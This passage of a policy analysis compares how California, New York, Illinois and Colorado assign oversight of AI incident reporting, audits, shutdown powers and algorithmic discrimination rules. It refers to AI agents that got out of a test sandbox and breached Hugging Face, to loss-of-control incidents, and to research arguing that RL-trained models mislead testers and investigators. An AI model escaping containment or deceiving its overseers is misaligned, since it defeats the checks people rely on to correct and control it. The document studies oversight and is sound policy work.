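Better tracing, the second item on that list, addresses a problem that no reporting deadline can fix. A developer's deadline starts when it discovers an incident, and in July Hugging Face knew about the attack days before OpenAI did. Hugging Face could see that someone was in its systems but had to work without OpenAI's help. With better tracing, Hugging Face or a public body it called could have contacted OpenAI while the agents were still running.

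The attorney general's use of OpenAI's disclosures conflicts with the safe harbour idea. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, and other developers will have noticed that the figure then appeared in a lawsuit against it. Bonta could answer that the company disclosed the number under investigation, after giving the public a lower one, and so showed little of the early candour that a safe harbour should reward. Still, the episode strengthens the case for sending first reports to a body that does not sue, provided another body can investigate when the reports look incomplete.

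### Executive Order N-9-26

Governor Newsom issued his own response, *Executive Order N-9-26*, on the day GovAI published its brief. The order directed the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees areas such as state technology and procurement, to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by November 16. Cal OES was only to be consulted. The order could not widen the definition of a critical safety incident, since that takes an act of the Legislature.

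GovOps had to assess the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of at least four changes:

- Large frontier developers would have independent verification organizations (IVOs) on site to conduct periodic audits and evaluations. An IVO is a private body that the state approves to assess AI for safety.
- IVO-approved standards would govern independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file.
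- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an IVO would keep verifying that it works.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones.

The first three questions all depend on IVOs, which probably explains why GovOps led. Earlier in September, Newsom had signed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which set up the framework for these organizations. The order required GovOps to publish the criteria and application procedures by May 1, 2027. None of the four questions was about which agency should supervise frontier AI. But by choosing who wrote the recommendations, Newsom moved the centre of the state's AI safety work away from the emergency office.

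Newsom also signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The order brought forward GovOps's main work on this law to December 1, 2027. The law overlaps with SB 813, which roughly picks out a more expert group of the auditors that AB 1405 governs. An Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 describes an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise. An audit under that version of the bill could check compliance with state law or assess a system against an advanced safety standard.

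Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) points out. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a kill switch for the largest developers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said after the breach that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, according to Pho. It is hard to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breach, but an outside auditor might have asked, before the models got out of the sandbox, how well it was isolated.

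### The November recommendations

GovOps's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18, two days after Bonta sued. Four experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford.

The report goes beyond the four questions in the order, in particular by proposing a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The table combines the Governor of California's announcement with detail from Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

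| Proposed power | What it would involve | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Set baseline standards | Minimum rules on safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international standards | "The state"; GovOps is a plausible candidate |
| Verify compliance | Independent testing during training, development and deployment; the state could license auditors and revoke licences | Private IVOs, which GovOps would approve under SB 813 |
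| Receive incident reports | More kinds of incident, with 48 hours to report a critical one instead of 15 days | Cal OES, unless the Legislature moves the job |
| Order an emergency shutdown | Developers must show they can shut models down, and the state can order it if they refuse to contain a dangerous system | "State officials" |
| Cap recursive self-improvement | Limits on using AI to design AI, and disclosure of the computing power spent on automating AI development | "The state" |

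Only verification and incident reporting have an obvious place in existing law. GovOps is a plausible choice for the rest, since it wrote the report and will know the auditors. It would be fairly well suited to setting standards if it could hire people who understand frontier models. A cap on self-improvement would be much harder to enforce, because officials would need to know what a company is doing with its own computers months before it releases anything. Disclosure would help, but someone would have to check it. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing, thinks monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement should be the first priority for IVOs.

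Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so the labs will keep working with them. A company that chooses its own private auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year. The report suggests legislators consider having state officials assign evaluations, which would reduce this pressure but require officials who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which works on AI law and policy, praised the section on IVOs but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who pays and who selects.

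Bullock's comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable replies. It shows what supporters wanted next but is a poor guide to overall opinion. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing authority, and endorsed counting a company as a large frontier developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the Legislature from January on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Speaking for Anthropic, its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had been one of the three leaders of the expert group behind SB 53, also welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation.

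### Who could order a shutdown, and when

The most pointed objection is to the shutdown power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) argues that "emergency" is a matter of judgment, and that a law must also establish what evidence counts, who decides and whether the procedure works in practice. Otherwise, whoever holds the power will have to make up the criteria under pressure. The article also warns that turning off a model could cause a second emergency if hospitals or banks have built software on it, and officials would need to know about these dependencies beforehand.

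Supporters have a partial answer. The report proposes that the state use the power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, which is more specific than a general emergency power. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models. Bullock had expected the kill-switch proposal to be of little use but was pleasantly surprised by the advice on how the authority should work. However, a refusal only shows that voluntary action has failed. The Legislature would still need to define how dangerous a system must be before the state can make a demand.

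Shutdown authority would have achieved nothing during the July attack, because OpenAI did not know that its models were involved and so could not have refused to stop them. It might have been more useful after July 21. Fifteen states wanted OpenAI to suspend the testing, but all they could do immediately was write a letter, and Bonta did not ask a court for an order until November. An official with shutdown authority could have paused the tests within days and allowed them to resume once someone had inspected the new sandbox. Pausing tests would interrupt research without affecting any hospital's software, so the threshold for ordering it could be lower than for shutting down a model that millions of people use.

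Cal OES has the round-the-clock staff for this job, but few people who could judge a developer's claim that its model is safely contained. GovOps will have better access to auditors but no comparable experience of emergencies. Both answer to the governor, which allows a fast decision but means a company only has to persuade one politician. The attorney general is elected separately and so is more independent, but normally has to convince a judge. One workable arrangement would let Cal OES issue a short order on an IVO's advice and require the attorney general to defend it in court within a few days. Legislators would have to write that sequence into the law, including what happens if the IVO and Cal OES disagree.

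### The definition or the agency?

The definition alone explains the missing report. OpenAI would have had no duty to report the breach under the wording that Newsom signed, even if the attorney general had remained the recipient, as in the July 2025 draft. An AI regulator with a large technical staff would not have received a report either.

But a better definition alone would not have changed much in this case. Under the older wording on financial loss, OpenAI would have had to file by August 5 at the latest, counting from its public announcement. The report required only a short, plain description, and OpenAI soon voluntarily published more than that. Cal OES could have passed the report to the attorney general, who already knew about the breach, but it could not have forced OpenAI to hand over the full list of incidents.

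That second weakness comes from giving the reports to an office without investigative powers. The Legislature could correct it by giving Cal OES those powers, or by requiring it to refer serious reports to an agency that has them. The attorney general's experience suggests that the powers matter but are not sufficient. Investigators used them to obtain the figure of more than 80 incidents, but by the state's own account OpenAI withheld most of what they wanted. Lawyers may also struggle to judge a technical explanation even when they get one.

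The definition matters far more for incidents that a developer keeps to itself. Bonta could investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had announced it. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents only from AI firms, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. If none of them had noticed an escape or chosen to publish it, neither Cal OES nor the attorney general would have heard of it.

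## New York's financial regulator and Illinois's emergency agency

New York and Illinois copied most of California's frontier AI law but gave the work to different kinds of agency. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, relies on the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois delays some duties by a year.

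The three states impose very similar duties and use the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue line and four kinds of critical safety incident. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the RAISE Act harmonizes directly with existing rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws together set a de facto national standard because developers will operate the same models nationwide.

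The same companies will soon owe nearly the same duties to a financial regulator in New York and an emergency agency in Illinois. This is close to a natural experiment on which kind of agency does the job better, though the comparison is imperfect because the legislatures also gave the two agencies different powers.

### How New York's emergency agency lost its role

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did give an emergency agency a role. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The division would also have received a redacted copy of each developer's safety protocol and could have asked for a fuller one.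 It would have had no power to make rules or impose fines.

Other parts of the bill were much stricter than California's law. They would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

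Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She first proposed replacing it with wording taken almost entirely from California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated to restore some provisions that differed from SB 53, including the 72-hour deadline. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The rewritten version dropped the ban on unsafe releases, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and gave the homeland security division's role to the new DFS office.

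According to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), state officials said the choice of DFS built on its experience with complex, high-risk industries. Kaitlin Asrow, then the department's acting superintendent, said DFS had already helped shape the responsible use of AI in financial services. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that DFS has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

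These are reasons to pick DFS, but they don't explain what was wrong with the homeland security division. The bargaining over the bill may have mattered more. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Assembly Member Alex Bores, presented the new office as one way New York had gone beyond California. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), he stressed that the office would be dedicated to this work, funded by developers and able to issue rules. Lawmakers who wanted such an office had an obvious reason to put it in a department that already wrote rules for companies and supervised them.

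### What the New York office can do

The final text, published by the New York State Senate, refers only to "an office" that reports to the superintendent of DFS. In January 2026 Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust within the department to enforce a suite of AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the office, whatever its name, has authority over large AI developers operating in New York, not just those in finance.

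A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its share of the office's running costs before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the ownership or other details change. The system works more like a register than a licence, because the Act gives the office no grounds for turning down a developer that files accurately and pays.

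After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or correct false information. A developer that refused to comply for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company in this class. The attorney general could also sue the developer for failing to submit a required document.

New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does. If a developer's engineers find logs on Monday, March 1, 2027, that give them good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, the company must report to the New York office within 72 hours, by Thursday, even if it has not yet confirmed what happened. California would allow it until March 16. Seventy-two hours is still too slow for an attack in progress, and for imminent danger to life New York has the same 24-hour rule as California.

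The office must review developers' reports and consider sending them to the attorney general. California requires less of Cal OES. But the New York office decides for itself which reports to forward, and only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

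The biggest difference from Cal OES is that the office can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act. It may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as requirements to provide information after an incident. For example, it could require a developer to explain the cause of an incident a month after reporting it, once its engineers understand what went wrong.

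It is less clear whether the office could use this power to demand reports of near misses. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably not be reportable there either. The June 2025 version of the bill would have been more likely to cover it, because it included unrequested autonomous behaviour and critical failures of technical controls if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The office could argue that a rule on near misses serves the Act's purpose. A developer would answer that the legislature had already decided which incidents count, and that being allowed to "consider" a requirement does not give the office power to impose one. A judge might accept either reading. Cal OES has no comparable clause.

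### Illinois adds the attorney general and an auditor

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives IEMA-OHS a role much like that of Cal OES but adds some of a regulator's tools. The agency sets up the reporting system, receives summaries of risks from internal use and prepares an annual report. It also keeps a register of large developers, who must file a disclosure statement every year from January 1, 2027. It can fine them $1,000 a day over that statement, as in New York. The Act does not give the agency a general power to make rules.

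Large developers pay for all this. Each owes a pro rata share of what the agency expects to spend on the Act in the current year, plus a share of any shortfall from earlier years. This funding could help an emergency agency considerably, since Cal OES has to compete for its small SB 53 allocation with disaster grants and every other claim on the state budget. If six companies split the cost of a $6 million office equally, each would pay $1 million, or at most 0.2% of its revenue.

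Illinois also addresses a gap in California's law, under which the office that reads incident reports cannot investigate and does not have to tell the office that can. Illinois requires developers to send each report to both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general within 72 hours, and both must review it. Illinois protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they raise concerns with either office.

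Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which have the same limits as New York's. If IEMA-OHS suspects that a developer is hiding something, it cannot bring the case itself. The arrangement will therefore depend on whether its staff and the attorney general's lawyers talk to each other. The Act helps by requiring consultation on the reporting system and the annual report.

Illinois's largest addition is an annual outside audit, similar to a requirement that California's legislature removed from SB 53. Large developers must write and publish a safety framework from January 1, 2028, and must start hiring independent auditors on the same date, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor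 to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details, so the state may see less of the evidence than the private auditor did.

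The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so an auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, which gives a diligent auditor a reason to check anyway.

Illinois bars financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor under SB 315, whereas California officials have suggested that the state assign one.

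One clause could let developers opt out of most of the Illinois system. IEMA-OHS must designate federal laws or guidance that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's rules on incidents and audits. A developer that chooses to follow a designated standard counts as complying with the whole Act to the extent that it meets that standard. In California and New York, the equivalent clause covers only incident reporting. New York also requires the developer to send copies of its federal reports to the office, which Illinois does not. The clause will have no effect until a suitable federal standard exists, but the emergency agency could then be left with a register of companies and little other information.

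| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Recipient of developers' incident reports | Cal OES | New office in DFS | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from confirmation or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
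| Agency's rulemaking power | Only to designate federal reporting standards | General power to implement the Act | No general power |
| Funding | State budget | Fees from large developers | Fees from large developers |
| Mandatory outside audits | None | None | Annual |
| Enforcer | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million; the office can fine $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million; IEMA-OHS can fine $1,000 a day over disclosure statements |

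Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes a smaller difference that could matter to whoever reads the frameworks. California asks how a developer "approaches" each risk, while New York asks how it "handles" them. Illinois kept California's verb. New York's verb may mean that the state expects more than a general outline of the developer's process. New York also requires the description to be detailed, so a vague framework could itself break the law.

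### Would a bank supervisor do this better?

The argument for a financial regulator is mostly that it has much more practice than an emergency agency at supervising companies. Bank supervisors visit the same companies year after year, read files that the public never sees, and raise many problems in private before they become scandals. The banks pay for this supervision. The approach seems to suit frontier AI because there are only a few large developers, the important facts are inside the companies, and publishing some of those facts would help criminals.

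The fees are a weak argument for DFS in particular. Illinois gave an emergency agency nearly the same funding system, so a legislature can get fee funding without choosing a financial regulator. DFS may be better at calculating and collecting the fees, but with so few companies paying, the work can't be very difficult.

All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests and restrict access to the summaries of internal risks, so on paper they don't differ much on confidentiality either. DFS has spent years dealing with companies about weaknesses in their cybersecurity, so its staff should know how to store a sensitive document and what to ask about stolen model weights. They may not be able to judge a claim that a model had deceived its developer, but nothing suggests that staff at IEMA-OHS could do it any better.

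Examination would be the real advantage, but the RAISE Act does not expressly let the office examine a developer, inspect its systems or test a model. DFS may have some investigative powers under other statutes, and the office could require more paperwork by rule, but a developer could more easily challenge an on-site inspection. A bank usually cooperates with its supervisor partly because the supervisor can restrict its business. The AI office has no similar power over a developer that files its statement and pays its share.

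Illinois, which chose the emergency agency, has something closer to a bank examination than New York does. From 2028, a private auditor will audit each large developer once a year and review documents the public cannot see. But IEMA-OHS will depend on what the auditor notices and what the developer leaves unredacted. The argument for a financial supervisor would be considerably stronger if DFS staff had the same access as the auditor.

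Even with full access, an AI examiner would mostly have the developer's own framework to compare a model with, whereas bank examiners have decades of accounting rules and legal requirements that let them tell when a bank is short of capital. Models are also harder to inspect than loans, which stay the same when an examiner looks at them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, have incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimize this.

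An agency can also neglect a new job in favor of its main one. Biber's argument about agencies with several goals applies to DFS, which could easily treat bank failures as more urgent than AI reports that rarely describe any harm. New York has reduced this risk by creating a separate office and letting DFS charge developers for its full cost, so DFS would not have to take money from bank supervision to hire a machine-learning specialist. Illinois has the fees but does not require a separate office, so the people who read AI reports could end up answering emergency calls during a flood.

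DFS looks better suited to routine supervision, mainly because it can make rules and has experience overseeing companies. IEMA-OHS looks better suited to an incident that is hurting people now, since it can coordinate a response. Most of the work under both laws is routine, which favours New York's choice. But the type of agency explains less of the difference than one might expect, and a legislature could remove much of that difference by giving IEMA-OHS the power to make rules and a few permanent specialists.

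### What the comparison could show after January

Neither agency has received a report under its state's law yet, so there is no evidence about which performs better. But states can assign fees, registration and a 72-hour deadline to very different kinds of agency, since New York chose its financial regulator and Illinois chose its emergency agency.

Evidence will arrive slowly. Cal OES must start publishing annual reports in January 2027, the New York office in January 2028 and IEMA-OHS by January 2029. The reports will contain anonymized totals, perhaps of only a few incidents. A year with no reported incidents could mean that developers were careful, that they hid incidents, or that nothing met the definition, and the totals alone wouldn't show which.

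It will also be hard to tell what caused any difference. If the New York office learns more from developers than IEMA-OHS does, this could be because DFS has good supervisors or because only New York's office can write new reporting rules. If Illinois sues more often, the most likely reason is that its attorney general automatically receives every report. And nobody could credit a fall in incidents to any one agency, because the same companies will be complying with all three laws, if those laws survive federal pressure on state AI regulation.

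A single incident reported in all three states would be more informative. The agencies would receive nearly the same facts, so an observer could compare how soon each asked a useful follow-up question, whether it called in someone with technical knowledge and whether anybody warned the victims. Much of this would remain confidential, but legislators could ask the agencies how they responded. It would be worth deciding now what records the agencies should keep.

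The overlap may also weaken one argument for Cal OES, that a company might write frankly to an office that cannot sue it. From January, the company must report the same incident to the attorney general of Illinois. Lawyers will probably prepare one careful version for all three states, because inconsistencies could look like concealment. If so, California's choice of an office that cannot sue will have little effect on what developers admit. California's 15-day deadline may matter less too, since a developer that has already reported to New York and Illinois gains little by making Cal OES wait.

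### Incidents outside all three laws

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey assesses the three state laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point. He reasons that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, while transparency requirements hold developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument for the transparency requirements the laws share, and it also suggests how New York should use its broader powers. A rule prescribing a particular safety test could be out of date within a year, but a rule requiring developers to explain the causes of an incident would probably last longer. The RAISE Act's clause on additional requirements refers to reporting and publication, so it fits the second kind of rule better.

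Transparency depends on asking the right companies. Matias and Zhang object that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, whose danger also depends on how autonomous they are, where people deploy them and which tools they can use. They want criteria based on those features instead. A small model with access to a company's payment system might do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions.

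Their most worrying example comes from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that, in the researchers' words, "adapts its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next". Whoever released such a worm might have no connection with the model's developer. Because anyone can download and run open-weight models, the developer may never learn how people are using them. The 72-hour clock would not start, because no frontier developer would know about the incident.

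Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of deployment. They also want common standards for reporting and post-incident analysis, because otherwise two companies could describe the same event in ways that nobody can compare. They argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

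They summarize the RAISE Act as including regular audits and guidance on when a developer should not deploy a model, but the final text contains neither. New York therefore has less protection than they assume, which if anything strengthens their case. Their case is weaker on practical grounds. By their account, hundreds of thousands of agent tools were already in use by early 2026, and an office that received a report every time one misbehaved would need a very good way of sorting the reports. Frontier thresholds at least keep the number of reports low enough for a small staff to read.

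The New York office could not adopt most of this by rule, because the Act applies only to frontier models. If the legislature widened the Act, the choice of agency would look different again. DFS already supervises the banks and insurers that might deploy financial agents, so it could add AI incidents to its requirements for them. It does not supervise hospitals, where a scheduling agent might fail, and a fast-moving worm would call for the kind of coordination that New York's homeland security division routinely provides.

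## Colorado's attorney general and the law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, dealt with the everyday harms that the frontier laws leave out, such as a biased hiring score or an unfairly refused loan. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and it was the country's first comprehensive state AI law, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Its aim came from civil rights law, but the legislature put it in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and made the attorney general its only enforcer. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and, before it took effect, replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law with the same enforcer.

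### A civil rights duty in a consumer protection law

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Developers of these systems and the businesses that used them, called deployers, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination to include disparate impact as well as unequal treatment.

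A duty of care is vague on its own, so the law attached procedures to it. Most deployers had to have a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment of each high-risk system at least once a year. The assessment had to examine whether the system posed a risk of discrimination and what the deployer had done about it. Deployers that followed the procedures gained a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general, who could also demand to see the assessments.

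These procedures suited the hiring tool that pushes older applicants to the bottom of the list, because the employer has all the scores and the law would have required it to look for the pattern. Checking that search for age discrimination is civil rights work, and the Colorado Department of Law (2026), which the attorney general runs, calls SB 24-205 the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act". But the department's Consumer Protection Section is writing the state's AI rules, according to the draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026).

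The Consumer Protection Act allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer separately, so an employer that wronged 400 applicants could in theory owe $8 million. The Act normally lets district attorneys and injured consumers sue too, but SB 24-205 let only the attorney general enforce its requirements, probably to reassure businesses that they would face one public enforcer rather than a series of class actions.

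### Delay and the federal campaign

Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 they passed a bill (SB 25B-004, according to Braidwood 2026) that moved the date to June 30, 2026.

Federal politicians were meanwhile trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Their main tool was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The first big attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which gave Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a rule that might force AI models to produce false results. The order told federal agencies to attack state AI laws from several directions:

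- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list the most burdensome ones, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- The FTC was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that makes a company alter truthful AI outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
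- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress, though one that left some areas, including child safety, to the states.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress has authorized, or a court ruling. The order's immediate effect was to threaten states with lawsuits and lost money. The order also reaches beyond Colorado, since a national reporting standard could displace the incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require.

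Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed a lawsuit challenging SB 24-205 in April 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The Justice Department also filed a complaint, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to KPA, which sells compliance services. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer.

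Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, four days after the court's order. According to Proskauer's summary, it passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. The plan to replace the old law predates xAI's suit, because a state working group had already produced a replacement in March, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). The suit may have hurried legislators along, but the executive order, which came three months before the draft, is a more plausible influence on the draft itself.

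### What the new law dropped and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output used in decisions about individuals. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the bill drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. The remaining provisions mostly give rights to people who have already received a bad decision.

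| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None, though existing anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessments | At least once a year | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Notice that software is involved | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
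| After an adverse decision | The principal reasons and a chance to correct data | A description of the decision and the software's role, and a chance to correct data |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

Suppose a 58-year-old in Denver applies for a job in February 2027, and the employer's software scores her near the bottom of 400 applicants. The employer must tell her on its careers page that it uses such software. If it rejects her on March 1, it has until March 31 to explain in plain language what part the software played. She can then ask for the name of the product, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. If the data wrongly shows a two-year gap in her employment, she has the right to correct that, but not the score itself, and to ask for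 a person to reconsider the decision.

These rights could help her a great deal if her file contains a mistake, but much less if the software marks down everyone over 50. In that case her data would be accurate, and a reviewer looking at one application would have no reason to compare outcomes by age. The 2024 law would have required someone to look for that kind of problem, but the new law leaves it to whoever brings a discrimination case.

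SB 26-189 does make such a case easier to start, because a rejected applicant will know that software was involved and can find out who made it. The law confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. Courts must divide fault between them, but a developer is liable only when the deployer used the product as the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

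The legislature left oversight of some decisions to existing regulators. Insurers count as complying with SB 26-189 in their insurance business if they follow a separate Colorado statute that bans unfair discrimination through algorithms and predictive models, and the state's insurance commissioner may write new disclosure rules for them. The law's main duties do not apply to medical devices under FDA oversight, or to most decisions by hospitals and other organizations covered by federal health privacy law. The duties still apply to those organizations' employment decisions.

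The attorney general's share is still very large. Colorado's law has no minimum business size and also covers nonprofits, while California's comparable privacy rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work and assumed it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week. The department has other consumer protection staff, but this is a tiny addition for a law that applies to employers, landlords, lenders and schools across the state.

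Until 2030 the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks a fix is possible. He can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028 his office must report to the legislature how many cases it has filed and how often it has offered a chance to fix a violation. This duty expires with the 60-day rule, so the law guarantees the legislature only two reports.

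### How the attorney general filled in the law

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law's main duties take effect. His office published a first draft on August 11 and an interim draft on October 6, then held a hearing on October 26. Attorney General Weiser adopted the rules on November 19, but they were not yet final in early December, according to recruiting specialist Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*.

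The hardest question was when software "materially influences" a decision, since the law's notices and rights depend on it. Under the statute, the software's output must be more than a minimal ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected that this test is much easier to meet than California's, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer whose recruiters read every score and then make up their own minds might be covered by Colorado's law but not by California's rules.

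The interim draft presumed that an output had materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". A deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence, such as evidence that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that this confuses correlation with causation. In the Chamber's comments on the interim draft, Crenshaw (2026) points out that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so the rule "penalizes accuracy". This is a fair criticism of the trigger, because a good recruiter and a good tool should often agree. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer knows how long the recruiter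 spent on an application and what else she read, which the rejected applicant has no way of finding out.

The adopted rules seem to have removed the wording that the Chamber disliked, but the Chamber won't welcome the change. In the passages Staney quotes, the presumption applies when the software produces a score, ranking or similar output about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The decision no longer has to agree with the output, though an employer can use a decision that went against the software as one kind of evidence in rebuttal. One of the rules' examples is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their scores. The presumption applies to her, but she can probably rebut it if she can document her review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

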